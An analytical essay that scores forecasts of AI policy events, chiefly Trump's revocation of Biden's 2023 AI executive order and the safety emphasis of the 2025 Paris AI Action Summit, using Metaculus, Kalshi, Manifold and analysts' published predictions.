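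A forecast of 88.5% has an excellent Brier score of 0.013, but it was made after Trump had won. The community's forecast before the election would be a better test. Metaculus' page shows only the final forecast, but the average forecast can be roughly estimated from the community's Baseline score of 8.0, which is also on the page.

Early resolution lowered the score to 8.0, below the median Baseline score of +17 that Metaculus reports across all questions resolved by November 2023. Metaculus counts the days after an early resolution as zeros, and this question lasted only 367 of its scheduled 1,748 days, so zeros made up 79% of the average. Someone who had entered 99.9% in the first minute and never changed it would have scored only about 21.

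Removing the zeros gives the average score while the question was live:

$$8.0 \times \frac{1748}{367} \approx 38.1$$

Solving the Baseline formula for p then gives the probability that would have earned 38.1 if the community had held it throughout:

$$p = 2^{(38.1/100)\,-\,1} \approx 0.65$$

So the community's average forecast was about 65%. This is a geometric mean, because the score averages logarithms. Many forecast histories would fit it. A community that spent half the time at 50% and half at 85% would have earned almost the same score. A steady forecast of 88.5% from the start would not fit, because it would have earned about 17.

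The average before the election was lower still. If the community forecast stayed at 88.5% for all 75 days between the result and the revocation, its average over the preceding 292 days must have been about 60%. Assuming 80% or 95% after the election instead would change the earlier average only slightly, to 62% or 59%.

### Kalshi's contract

Kalshi offered a contract on the order only after the 2024 presidential election. *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a register kept by the CFTC, the federal regulator of such exchanges, lists the contract as certified on 8 November 2024. Trading began the next day. The contract would pay out if Trump repealed or modified the order before 1 May 2025, roughly the end of his first 100 days in office, according to the rules in Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden's AI order* (2024).

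Traders in Kalshi's contract already knew who would be president, so its price would have been a direct estimate of how likely Trump was to keep his promise reasonably soon. Kalshi's page gives the rules and the total volume, $38,220, but no prices, and no other record of them seems to survive, so the contract can't be scored.

The Metaculus figure also cannot substitute for the missing Kalshi price. Kalshi's deadline was three and a half years earlier, which should have made its price lower. But Kalshi's rules accepted any modification, while Metaculus required a material one, and that difference should have made Kalshi's price higher.

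Even a surviving price would have needed careful handling, because the volume was about a fourteenth of what Polymarket recorded on SB 1047, and some evidence suggests that Kalshi's thinly traded contracts were less accurate than its popular ones. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) used trading data supplied by Kalshi to compare its 2024 election prices with poll-based forecasts. Kalshi did better in the presidential race but worse in 24 House of Representatives contests, on which people traded only $236,000 in total. Its Brier score in those contests was 0.241, against 0.192 for the polling site FiveThirtyEight. The House contracts ran for only six days, and Crane and Strumpf caution that they can't separate the effect of low volume from that of a bad week.

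Kalshi also barred anyone with material non-public information from trading. That would have excluded members of Trump's transition team who knew what he planned to sign.

### Separating the election from the decision

Before the vote, a forecast about the order combined a forecast about the election with a forecast about what the winner would do:

$$P(\text{revoked}) = P(\text{Trump wins}) \times P(\text{revoked if he wins}) + P(\text{Harris wins}) \times P(\text{revoked or amended if she wins})$$

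Suppose, for illustration, that Trump and Harris each have a 50% chance of winning, that Trump is 90% likely to revoke the order if he wins, and that Harris is 10% likely to revoke or materially amend it if she wins. The overall probability of revocation or material amendment is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. That forecast can look uninformed even if the forecaster is 90% sure that Trump would keep his promise to revoke the order.

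The 10% for Harris may make sense even though she supported the order, because the Metaculus question would have counted a material amendment as Yes even if it made the order stricter. In a newsletter published before the election, *A Preview of AI Priorities Under the Next Presidential Administration*, the law firm Mintz wrote that Harris would "likely protect and build on" the order. Building on it over four years could easily have involved amending it.

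Play-money traders also expected a Democratic president to keep acting on AI. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a copy of some Manifold listings, shows a 73% chance of a new executive order or law on AI before the 2026 midterm elections if Biden won, and 86% if Trump won. Those markets did not cover revocation, and a new order could have left the old one in place, so 73% is far too high an estimate of the chance that Harris would have revoked the 2023 order.

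### What the election markets implied

The illustrative 90% and 10% can be combined with real election prices. In mid-July 2024, after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally, Polymarket's price for a Trump victory rose from 60% to 72% (Rowe, 2024, *Trump victory odds on crypto markets jump to 72% post-shooting*). Biden then withdrew, and by 15 August the price had fallen to just below 45% (Webster, 2024, *Traders on Polymarket are betting on Harris’s odds of beating Trump*). On 17 October it was 62%, according to *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), a study of Polymarket's trading records.

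The race tightened again just before the vote. *Prediction markets suddenly shift away from Trump as campaign enters final stretch* (Ma, 2024) reported that on 3 November Trump's chance of winning was 51% on Kalshi, down from a high of 64.6% five days earlier, and 54% on Interactive Brokers. On PredictIt, Trump contracts cost 51 cents and Harris contracts 54 cents, which gives Trump about a 49% chance when the prices are rescaled to total 100%.

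| Date (2024) | Market | Trump wins | Implied chance of revocation or amendment | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Polymarket | 72% | 68% | 0.10 |
| 15 August | Polymarket | 45% | 46% | 0.29 |
| 17 October | Polymarket | 62% | 60% | 0.16 |
| 3 November | Kalshi | 51% | 51% | 0.24 |
| After the result | None needed | 100% | 90% | 0.01 |

(In the July row, the branch for Harris stands for any winner other than Trump.)

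Between mid-July and mid-August, the implied chance of revocation fell by 22 points, although Trump's promise had not changed. By comparison, raising the estimated chance that he would keep his word from 80% to 95% on 3 November would have added less than eight points.

The Brier score is another way to measure how much of the uncertainty came from the election. On 3 November, a forecaster who accepted the illustrative numbers would have expected a score of about 0.25. Once they knew the winner, they would have expected 0.09, because either result still left a 10% chance of being wrong. Learning the election result would have removed 64% of the expected error. For a question limited to Trump's first 100 days, like Kalshi's, the figure is higher because Harris would have had little reason to revoke the order so early. If her chance of doing so was 2%, learning the result would have removed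 about 78% of the expected error.

The split also allows a rough estimate of what the Metaculus forecasters thought a Democrat would do. If they had always thought Trump would have an 88.5% chance of revoking or amending the order once elected, and gave him a 55% chance of winning on average, their pre-election average of 60% would imply a 26% chance of revocation or amendment under a Democrat. With a 50% or 60% chance of a Trump win, that figure would be 32% or 18%, respectively. They may have doubted Trump's promise more before he won, which would make the Democratic figure higher. In any case, the question's broad wording seems to have noticeably affected the forecast.

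### How good the election prices were

Because the chance of revocation depended so heavily on the election, a forecaster's choice of election forecast could affect their estimate more than their opinion of Trump's AI policy. Crane and Strumpf found that Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5% from 7 October to election day, and Kalshi's was 2.4 points lower. The leading poll-based models averaged 50% or 51%. With the illustrative numbers, a forecaster using Polymarket would have put the probability of revocation about seven points higher than one using the models.

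Polymarket scored best, with an average daily Brier score of 0.166. Kalshi scored 0.185, and the three polling models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. All thirty days of scores depend on one election, so these differences are limited evidence of forecasting skill. The forecasters that gave Trump the highest chances were bound to score best if he won and worst if he lost. The seven battleground states add little independent evidence, since Trump won all of them. Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight scored almost the same in nineteen Senate races, where the winners were more varied, with 0.090 and 0.094 respectively.

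Critics had argued during the campaign that the markets favoured Trump because young men dominated them. Crane and Strumpf found that 86% of Kalshi's election traders were male and half were under 30. Yet people who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris, and people who made more than 100 trades supplied 93% of the volume. The side these frequent traders took was unrelated to how their home areas voted. This is fairly good evidence that Kalshi's price did not just reflect its users' political preferences.

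It is less informative about Polymarket, which had different users and where one trader reportedly built a Trump position of more than $30 million. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of Polymarket's lead over Kalshi came from that trader. If much of it did, Polymarket's better score was partly luck.

### Believing the promise

Forecasters could have used a much simpler method. If they assumed that Trump would revoke the order on his first day, as he had said he would, and that Harris would leave it alone, then the chance of revocation was the same as Trump's chance of winning, which they could take from the election market's price.

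Using the election market's odds of a Trump win as the probability of revocation would have worked well. Because Trump won and revoked the order, these forecasts would have had the same Brier score before the vote as the market they copied, which over the last month was 0.166 for Polymarket and 0.185 for Kalshi. The Metaculus community's average of about 60% before the election corresponds to a score of roughly 0.16. The comparison is loose, because the Metaculus average covers almost ten months and its question could resolve Yes in more ways. Still, there is no sign that thinking about AI policy gave the community an advantage over people who only followed the election.

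After the election, the rule would have done slightly better, since a forecast of 99% scores 0.0001, against 0.013 for the community's 88.5%. Over many such promises, though, forecasting 99% would do better only if presidents kept more than about 94% of them, the midpoint between the two forecasts. This is because the higher forecast scores worse whenever a promise is broken.

It is hard to establish whether presidents keep 94% of such promises. Mintz warned that campaign statements often fail to predict how a president will govern, but gave no rate. Tech Policy Press cited precedents for quick reversals: Biden rescinded six Trump-era measures on his first day, and Barack Obama cancelled a George W. Bush order on presidential records. These examples show that some new presidents act at once, but there is no base rate without a count of the similar promises that presidents quietly dropped.

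Campaign promises in general would also be too broad a comparison class, much as all California bills were too broad for SB 1047. Keeping a promise to cut prices or pass a law depends on other people, whereas Trump had named a single document, set a date and needed only his own signature. In the rest of his sentence, about AI and censorship, he set the same date but did not explain what a ban would involve, so a forecaster would have struggled to write resolution criteria for it.

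The promise was also easy to keep. Mintz (2025) described the repeal as partly a symbolic way for Trump to set himself apart from Biden. Agencies had already completed most of their tasks under the order, so he had little practical work to undo and few people to disappoint.

There were some reasons to doubt that Trump would revoke the order. After the election, Transformer noted that Elon Musk, by then close to Trump, had supported SB 1047 and wanted some kind of AI regulator. It also noted that AI policy in Trump's first term had been remarkably similar to Biden's, and concluded that it was "very hard to say" what Trump would do next. That uncertainty was reasonable for AI policy as a whole, but it was a weak argument against revocation. The same article reported that Trump's allies had drafted a replacement order, and replacing Biden's order would normally mean revoking it.

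The community's final forecast of 88.5% looks too cautious, because the question would have resolved No only if Trump had left the order materially intact for almost four years after promising to cancel it on his first day. The scoring system may partly explain this. A Metaculus forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, and moving from 88.5% to 99% for the whole period between the election and the revocation would have added only 0.7 points to a forecaster's score. Perhaps few of the thirty forecasters thought that was worth returning to update their forecasts.

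The even cruder rule that Trump would reverse whatever Biden had done would have been less reliable. MPR News' *Politics and Election News* (2025) reported on 24 January that Trump wanted to keep one of Biden's last-minute orders, which opened more federal land to AI data centres. Biden issued that order after the campaign, so Trump had made no campaign promise to cancel it.

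## Published predictions by analysts, law firms and annual forecast lists

Lawyers and policy analysts also predicted what Trump would do with Biden's AI order, but unlike the forecasters on Metaculus, they almost never gave a percentage. Some named a month, others wrote that repeal was likely, and one large law firm wrote only that it "may" happen. None of these predictions looked wrong after Trump revoked the order, although some were much more definite than others.

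### From "will" to "may"

Roberts (2024), in *What to Expect in 2025*, made one of the firmest predictions. Roberts, a lawyer who edits AI coverage at the National Law Review, wrote on 15 December 2024 that Trump would revoke the order "in January 2025" and replace it with one that prioritized innovation and investment. Trump would take office on 20 January, so he would have only twelve days to do this. He revoked the order on 20 January and signed a replacement on 23 January.

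The employment law firm Fisher Phillips was nearly as definite, telling employers in *FP's Top 2025 Predictions for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 8 January, that Trump "will revoke" the order by February. The prediction was correct whether that meant the start or the end of the month.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, chose the narrowest window. Improve the News quotes him on 8 November as saying that there would "likely be a day one repeal". His date was bolder than Roberts's and his verb was weaker. A first-day repeal is also a January repeal, and a January repeal is also a repeal during Trump's term, so the probabilities have to satisfy

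$$P(\text{first day}) \le P(\text{by 31 January}) \le P(\text{during the term})$$

Someone who thinks a first-day repeal is 70% likely must therefore give at least 70% to each of the longer windows.

Mintz's *AI Under a Second Trump Administration*, published on 14 November 2024, called Trump "likely" to repeal "most if not all" of Biden's executive order on AI, "possibly even on day one". TIME's *What Donald Trump's Win Means For AI* said repeal would "likely" be his first major move on AI, but gave no date. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024) predicted more firmly that the administration "will repeal and replace" the order, though it would probably keep some elements, such as the cybersecurity guidelines.

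The wording could also shift within a single article. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *What's Next for U.S. AI Policy?* (2024) says the administration "is expected to repeal" the order, but two paragraphs later refers to "a possible repeal". "Is expected" also does not show whether the author shares the expectation.

The most tentative forecast was published closest to the repeal. *US Federal Regulation of AI Is Likely To Be Lighter* (Kumayama, Levi and Ridgway, 2025) told clients of the law firm Skadden in January that the administration "may repeal some or all" of Biden's executive order on AI, and that it remained to be seen which parts. Trump had by then been promising for more than a year to cancel all of it.

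Other articles made no scorable forecast of repeal. Clifford Chance's *AI Pulse Check* explained that a new administration could overturn the order, which is true of any executive order. Inside Global Tech (2024) reported Trump's stated intentions, writing that the incoming administration "plans to revoke" it. TechTarget's *What the election of former President Trump means for AI* did predict that Trump would "likely cut or dilute" the order, but almost any change would have made that prediction correct.

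| Source | Date | Verb | Deadline | How much of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | 15 December 2024 | "will" | End of January | All |
| Fisher Phillips | 8 January 2025 | "will" | "By February" | All |
| R Street Institute | Election week 2024 | "will" | None | All, with some elements likely to return |
| Hammond, in Improve the News | 8 November 2024 | "will likely" | First day | All |
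| Mintz | 14 November 2024 | "is likely to" | None; first day "possible" | "Most if not all" |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | 18 December 2024 | "is expected to" | None | The order "in its current form" |
| Kumayama and colleagues | January 2025 | "may" | None | "Some or all" |

### Before and after the election

Every forecast in the table was made after Trump's victory, so the forecasters, like Kalshi's traders, already knew who would be president. Improve the News lists fifteen statements by outside commentators, the earliest from 6 November, the day after the vote.

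Analysts writing before the election were much vaguer, even when they discussed a Trump victory. In *One Year Into Biden's AI Order*, published on 30 October, Wang (2024) noted that a new president could rescind the order immediately, but wrote that what happened after November was "anyone's guess". She also cited a poll in which 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI over moving as fast as possible. Forecasters who gave that poll much weight would have moved in the wrong direction, as would those who relied on the polls in favour of SB 1047.

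An analyst could have avoided having to predict the election by making a conditional forecast, such as "if Trump wins, he will revoke the order in his first week". Readers could then have scored it only if he won. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's May 2024 article *Technology Policy* considered a Trump win but called the order's fate under him "unclear". Read as a 50% forecast, that earns a Brier score of 0.25, whereas a forecast that took Trump's pledge at face value would have scored close to zero, which is better.

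### Putting numbers on the words

Scoring a verbal forecast requires assigning a probability to its wording, and people disagree widely about what such wording means. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an example in a 1964 essay. In 1951 his staff had written of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

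Kent proposed that "probable", which he treated as a synonym of "likely", should mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and that "almost certain" should mean 93%, give or take about 6. He gave "may" and "might" no number because he reserved them for things whose chances an analyst could not estimate. The standards that American intelligence agencies adopted in 2015 instead define "likely" as 55–80% and "almost certainly" as 95–99%.

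The table below uses the 2015 ranges and treats an unqualified "will" as "almost certainly". For "may", it uses the 20–80% spread among Kent's colleagues, though this is a guess because they were interpreting a different phrase.

| Word | Assumed probability | Brier score if Trump revokes | Brier score if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will" | 95–99% | 0.0001–0.0025 | 0.90–0.98 |
| "Likely" | 55–80% | 0.04–0.20 | 0.30–0.64 |
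| "May" | 20–80% | 0.04–0.64 | 0.04–0.64 |

Roberts and Fisher Phillips have the best scores, at 0.0025 or lower. Mintz's "likely" scores 0.11 at the middle of its range, which is worse than the 0.013 of the last Metaculus forecast. The firm may well have been more confident than the word suggests. Lawyers have little reason to write "will" instead of "likely" about a politician's decision when the advice to the client would be the same, so the score measures Mintz's caution in print as much as its judgement.

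Readers can also interpret a probability word very differently from the writer. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to interpret sentences from United Nations climate reports, the volunteers put "very likely" well below the reports' defined minimum of 90%. A client who interpreted Mintz's "likely" in the same way might have taken it to mean a probability close to 50%.

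A forecaster who writes that Trump "may" revoke the order can decide what "may" meant once the outcome is known. If Trump revokes the order, the forecaster can say it meant 80%, which gives a Brier score of 0.04. If Trump leaves the order in place, the forecaster can say it meant 20%, which also scores 0.04. This works on every question, even if the forecaster knows nothing about any of them. A well-calibrated forecaster who honestly states a probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), and would have to be about 96% sure to expect a score of 0.04.

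Fixing the interpretation of "may" in advance prevents it from being reinterpreted after the outcome is known. If it is taken to mean 50%, the prediction gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Skadden also wrote "some or all", which would have covered the removal of a single section. Only a decision to leave the entire order in place could have counted against the prediction, and even that would have been consistent with "may".

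However, "will" earns a better average score than "likely" only if more than about 82% of such predictions come true. This calculation treats "will" as 97% and "likely" as 67.5%, the middles of their ranges.

### What the continuity view got right

The Foreign Policy Research Institute was cautious in its article because it found a "substantial and surprising overlap" between the AI policies of Trump's first term and those of Biden's presidency, including export controls, research funding and rules for the government's own use of AI. It thought that many parts of Biden's order might survive, but that a new administration might repeal the requirement, under the Defense Production Act, that companies report on their models.

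The article's forecast for the order itself was poor, because Trump revoked all of it. The article treated the order as a set of policies that a president would keep or drop one at a time. Revoking the whole order and restoring the useful parts later was simpler, and it made a clearer political statement. Several people who expected repeal had seen that Trump could revoke the order and still bring back parts of it. Hammond told TIME that he would not be surprised if a Trump order kept or even expanded some of the national security provisions.

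The article was right about the weakest part of the order, the reporting duty, which ended with the revocation. Much of what agencies had already produced survived. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that it was still uncertain what would happen to two White House memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The administration replaced both in April 2025, but the new versions kept the agencies' chief AI officers and required minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. The record on export controls is more mixed. Trump kept controls on advanced chips but let Nvidia sell some restricted ones to China.

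Safety oversight also came back into favour. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the administration was considering policies broadly similar to those it had criticised under Biden. Trump later signed an order that let AI companies volunteer for more government oversight, according to The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?* This voluntary scheme is weaker than Biden's reporting duty, and The Week quotes a description of the order as "relatively toothless". Still, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's forecast covered 2025 to 2029, and it looks more accurate for that whole period than for the first day.

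The article gets only limited credit for this because, like predictions that something "may" happen, it did not commit to an outcome. It said that the two administrations might differ in rhetoric but not in substance, or that rhetoric and substance might converge in a second Trump term, and that "either path is plausible".

Retrospective accounts also differed on how predictable January had been. Wiley's note introduced the revocation with "As expected". Shortly after the inauguration, a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that few had forecast how stark the contrast between the administrations would be. Both could be right, because nearly everyone expected the repeal, but the commentator was also thinking of the large AI partnership involving OpenAI that Trump announced the day after the repeal, which no campaign promise had described.

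### How a collection can flatter its forecasters

Improve the News makes it easy to see who expected what, but some of its dates are wrong or misleading. It dates Fisher Phillips' prediction to 14 February 2025, more than three weeks after the revocation, which makes the prediction look like hindsight. The firm's own publication is dated 8 January, and the same sentence appears in a copy of a companion list, *FP's Top 10 Workplace Predictions for 2025*, saved on 21 December 2024. Improve the News also dates Carnegie's essay to 15 December, three days before Carnegie published it.

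Another entry, dated 27 January 2025, contains the clearest forecasting error in the collection. It quotes an unnamed speaker who had "a very hard time believing" that the administration could eliminate the order entirely. The administration had done so a week earlier, though the speaker presumably made the remark before the inauguration.

Even with correct dates, a list of predictions compiled after the event can make forecasters look better than they were. People tend to repeat predictions that came true and forget those that failed, and forecasters have a motive to advertise their successes. Suppose that 60 of 100 analysts predict a repeal and 40 predict that the order will survive. After the repeal, a compiler finds half of the correct predictions but only a tenth of the wrong ones. The list then has 30 correct predictions and 4 wrong ones, so 88% of the forecasters on it were right,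 compared with 60% of the original group.

That probably did not happen here on a large scale. Improve the News kept a miss and several vague statements, and two articles it does not list also support this view. Goldman (2024), in *Think Donald Trump’s AI policy plans are predictable?*, found experts agreeing three days after the election that repeal was the most obvious thing Trump would do. The Washington Times (2024) reported that people expected him to reverse Biden's AI agenda. There is little evidence that many analysts predicted the order would survive intact.

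The agreement is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because the forecasters were not working independently. Most of them cited Trump's pledge or the party platform, and fifteen forecasts that rely on the same promise are closer to one independent forecast than to fifteen.

Analysts disagreed much more when they had no campaign promise to rely on, as with the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A lawyer at Baker McKenzie told Goldman that the institute was among the elements of Biden's policy most likely to be killed. Hammond thought most Republicans supported it, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace judged that its position "appears secure". The administration kept the institute but renamed it, so even the outcome has to be described carefully. The institute's future was harder to predict than that of Biden's executive order, and a better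 test of expertise.

A collection can also quote a good prediction and leave out the rest of its author's record. Roberts made about a dozen predictions on regulation in the same article. He correctly predicted that there would be no comprehensive federal AI law in 2025. He also expected a draft AI bill in Texas to fail. That version did fail, but the legislature passed a much narrower one under the same name in June 2025. Whether Roberts was right depends on whether the two count as the same bill, which is the kind of dispute that resolution criteria are meant to settle. His overall record is still good, but not as good as the one sentence in the collection suggests.

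### Lists whose authors grade themselves

Annual lists partly reduce selection bias because forecasters fix the whole list in advance and return to every item. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. It gives no probabilities, so readers can count correct predictions but cannot compute Brier scores.

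The October 2023 edition predicted limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments. The next year's edition marked this correct because the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul were voluntary. That grade is reasonable but open to dispute. In September 2024 the Council of Europe had opened a binding treaty on AI for signature, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had signed it. The treaty was not yet in force, and the people who made the prediction also decided whether the treaty exceeded "limited progress". They had also predicted little change, which is usually a safe forecast over twelve months.

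The October 2024 edition predicted that the European Union's AI Act would have a softer start than anticipated, after lawmakers worried that they had gone too far. It did not specify whose expectations counted or how to measure softness. Neither edition made a prediction about Biden's order, although the second appeared less than a month before the election. Forecasters who choose their own questions can omit difficult ones without being marked down.

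The 2025 edition was more specific, predicting that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* graded this as "partially resolved" after Trump signed an order in December 2025. But the prediction comes true only if both events happen, so it should not get partial credit for the order alone.

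Even the first half is arguable, because Trump's order tells the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court rather than banning them itself. State of AI acknowledged that this would affect the final grade, which it planned to give in October 2026. It said a clean hit would require a Supreme Court ruling, while lower-court injunctions would support a partial one. These criteria are useful, but State of AI published them after seeing the order. Publishing them with the original prediction would have left it less room to grade itself generously. It did admit that court cases rarely finish within twelve months and that it had known this when it made the prediction.

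Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, avoids vague words such as "likely" by attaching a percentage to each of its yearly predictions. According to a notice on Metaculus' *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?*, the platform hosted the writers' questions for 2025, offered $2,500 in prizes, and invited people to enter forecasts before Vox published its own on 1 January. Participants therefore could not copy the writers' numbers, and their forecasts can serve as a benchmark. A writer who gives 90% to something that happens has a Brier score of 0.01, but that is less impressive if the participants had already given it 95%.

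## Forecasts of what the Paris summit would emphasise

Almost nobody gave a probability for what the Paris summit would emphasise. The only market on the subject that seems to survive had ten traders and a price of 56%. Analysts wrote more about it, and several warned that safety would receive less emphasis, but by then France itself had announced much of the change.

### What governments agreed, and who refused

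The closing statement that the Prime Minister of Canada published has one short paragraph on safety. In that paragraph, governments praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise further work on transparency and on the risks AI poses to "information integrity". The statement contains no new promise to test models or restrain dangerous ones, and it omits Bletchley's warnings about deliberate misuse and loss of control, which France had endorsed fifteen months earlier. Most of the text concerns access to AI, jobs, energy and development. Its concrete products are a platform for "public interest AI" and observatories to study AI's effects on energy and work.

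Published counts of the signatories differ by more than the one already noted. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, counted 57 states and bodies, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Some governments may have signed late. Six of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley declaration are missing from the Canadian list. Wildeford (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, names Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines alongside the United States and the United Kingdom. China signed, although it had not joined the Seoul Declaration.

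The British government said that it agreed with much of the text but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not say enough about the harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Ministers repeated that explanation two weeks later in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Twycross (2025), in *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham*, gave it again in July and added that the UK had signed other summit agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street denied following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed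 with.

The United States declined to give reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the United States disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI safety researcher who attended, recalls a story in The Times that American officials had insisted on no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text omitted existential risk but mentioned the other two.

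According to The Spectator's transcript, Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". The European Commission promised €50 billion to add to the €150 billion that companies had pledged for European AI, on top of the investments France had secured.

### Ten traders and 183 mana

Camille Berger's Manifold market, *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety*, asked whether the summit would weaken existing safety commitments. The market stood at 56% in a copy of the page saved on 20 April 2025. Ten people had traded 183 mana between them, less than a fifth of the 1,000 mana that Manifold was offering each new user.

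The market closed on 1 March, more than two weeks after the summit. The last trade may therefore have come after the summit, in which case the 56% was not a forecast of it.

Berger's forecast is undated but was probably early, since its rationale discusses Bletchley and not Seoul, and Berger later had to move the closing date when the summit slipped to February 2025. The rationale was that France had filled what Berger called an AI safety board with people hostile to regulation aimed at existential risk, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the engineer Luc Julia. Berger added that the French media seemed hostile to concerns about existential risk or avoided them, and that France had an incentive to join a race towards more powerful AI. Berger weighed this against favourable signs from the UK summit and the EU, the chance that opinion would shift before the event, and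 Berger's own lack of training in geopolitics.

The point about incentives has held up best. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how France joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, eighteen months after France had proposed that the Act cover them. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former digital minister under President Emmanuel Macron, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. A forecaster could have known all this a year before Trump's re-election.

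Another comment on the page called it "misguided" to think that France was more inclined than the UK to encourage a race at the expense of safety. The objection has some merit, since the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the summit. But France's preferences mattered more for this question because France hosted the summit and chose the agenda. A further comment said that the number of commitments was a poor proxy for effective safety. Berger replied that the market was meant to measure only "the general dynamics".

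Shortly before the summit, a commenter claiming inside information wrote that the organisers had invited very few safety-conscious people and had kept safety out of their publicity. In a market this small, a modest bet would have moved the price a long way, so a final price of 56% looks odd. One explanation is that traders doubted how Berger would resolve the question. Take a trader who was 90% sure that Paris would sideline safety, but thought that the criteria would then produce a Yes only 60% of the time, and 10% of the time otherwise. That trader's price would be

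$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.55$$

These figures are invented, and perhaps nobody was watching the market. But the figures show how someone could be nearly certain about the summit and still have no reason to trade at 56%.

### Yes or No?

Under Berger's main rule, the question would resolve Yes if at least as many earlier commitments and proposals were "cancelled or denied" as new safety commitments were made. A second rule made it Yes if there were no new commitments, unless the most-read mainstream article on the summit portrayed work on existential risk positively or neutrally.

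The two rules can conflict. If governments cancelled nothing and promised nothing, both counts are zero and the main rule gives Yes, but a favourable article could make the answer No under the second rule. News outlets rarely publish readership figures for single articles, so nobody could have reliably checked which article was the most read.

It is also hard to count the commitments that were "cancelled or denied", because it is unclear whether a promise that someone quietly drops qualifies. No government formally cancelled a commitment in Paris. However, governments had agreed at Seoul to work on thresholds for severe risk from frontier models and aimed to develop proposals before Paris, and the Paris statement does not mention the thresholds. Mistral had also promised a safety framework at Seoul and, as Wildeford pointed out, had not produced one.

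As for new commitments, EPC's *The Paris Summit* found nothing substantial on safety in the declaration. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published frameworks beforehand, but they were keeping promises made at Seoul. A generous judge could add France's new institute for evaluating AI, a similar Chinese body, and the child-safety coalition that Jackson (2025) covers in *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. New commitments would then outnumber cancelled ones, and the answer would be No.

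Yes seems the better answer, because Berger wanted to capture the general direction and the leaders' statement contained no new safety commitment. The 56% would then have a Brier score of 0.19, slightly better than a coin toss at 0.25. If the answer is No, the score is 0.31, slightly worse than a coin toss. Berger seems never to have resolved the market. The saved copy shows no resolution seven weeks after the market closed, and no later copy appears to survive.

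### Written expectations, from the new name to the leaked draft

France had dropped "safety" from the Paris summit's title by the Seoul summit in May 2024, where governments were calling it the AI Action Summit. In July, Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that openness and innovation would inspire many countries more than a focus on future risks. But it also advised France to do more about risk than reject the existing framing, so the article was as much a recommendation as a prediction.

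Whitfield came closer to a forecast that August in *The AI Safety Summit process*, warning of "a real risk" that governments would sideline safety in favour of economic growth. The warning came about six months before the summit and named the outcome correctly. But like the lawyers' "may", "a real risk" would not have been wrong even if Paris had focused on safety as Bletchley did.

In *Can Europe get big tech on board at Paris AI Action Summit?*, a preview published in Chatham House's magazine on 9 December, Cole (2024) wrote that the summit would take place amid fears that the EU was falling behind America and China. This described well the mood in which European leaders would arrive. Cole also mentioned growing concern about regulatory oversight, but did not say which of the two concerns would dominate.

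In January, the Oxford research group GovAI published *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, in which Dennis, Clifford and colleagues recommended three aims: securing the future of the summit series, getting senior American and Chinese participation, and showing progress on earlier safety commitments. It would be unfair to score these aims as predictions, since people often recommend what they doubt will happen. Dennis and colleagues also noted that a broader agenda might dilute the focus on safety, and that it was unclear whether or how the Trump administration would engage.

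The article contains a few real predictions. It suggested that India might host the next summit, and India did. It correctly predicted that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, would come out as planned, although the Paris organisers gave it little prominence. But it was wrong about safety commitments when it concluded that "a continuation of this promising track record is expected" in France.

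Five days before the summit opened, Neuillé (2025) wrote in *From Safety To Action*, published by Tech Policy Press, that the event's new name signalled "a growth-oriented agenda". This drew on remarks by Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, who had said on a podcast that talk of safety tends to focus on risks and to stop people from being "on the front foot". Neuillé was more tentative about agreement between the United States and China on shared principles, which France could not announce by itself, and called it "uncertain".

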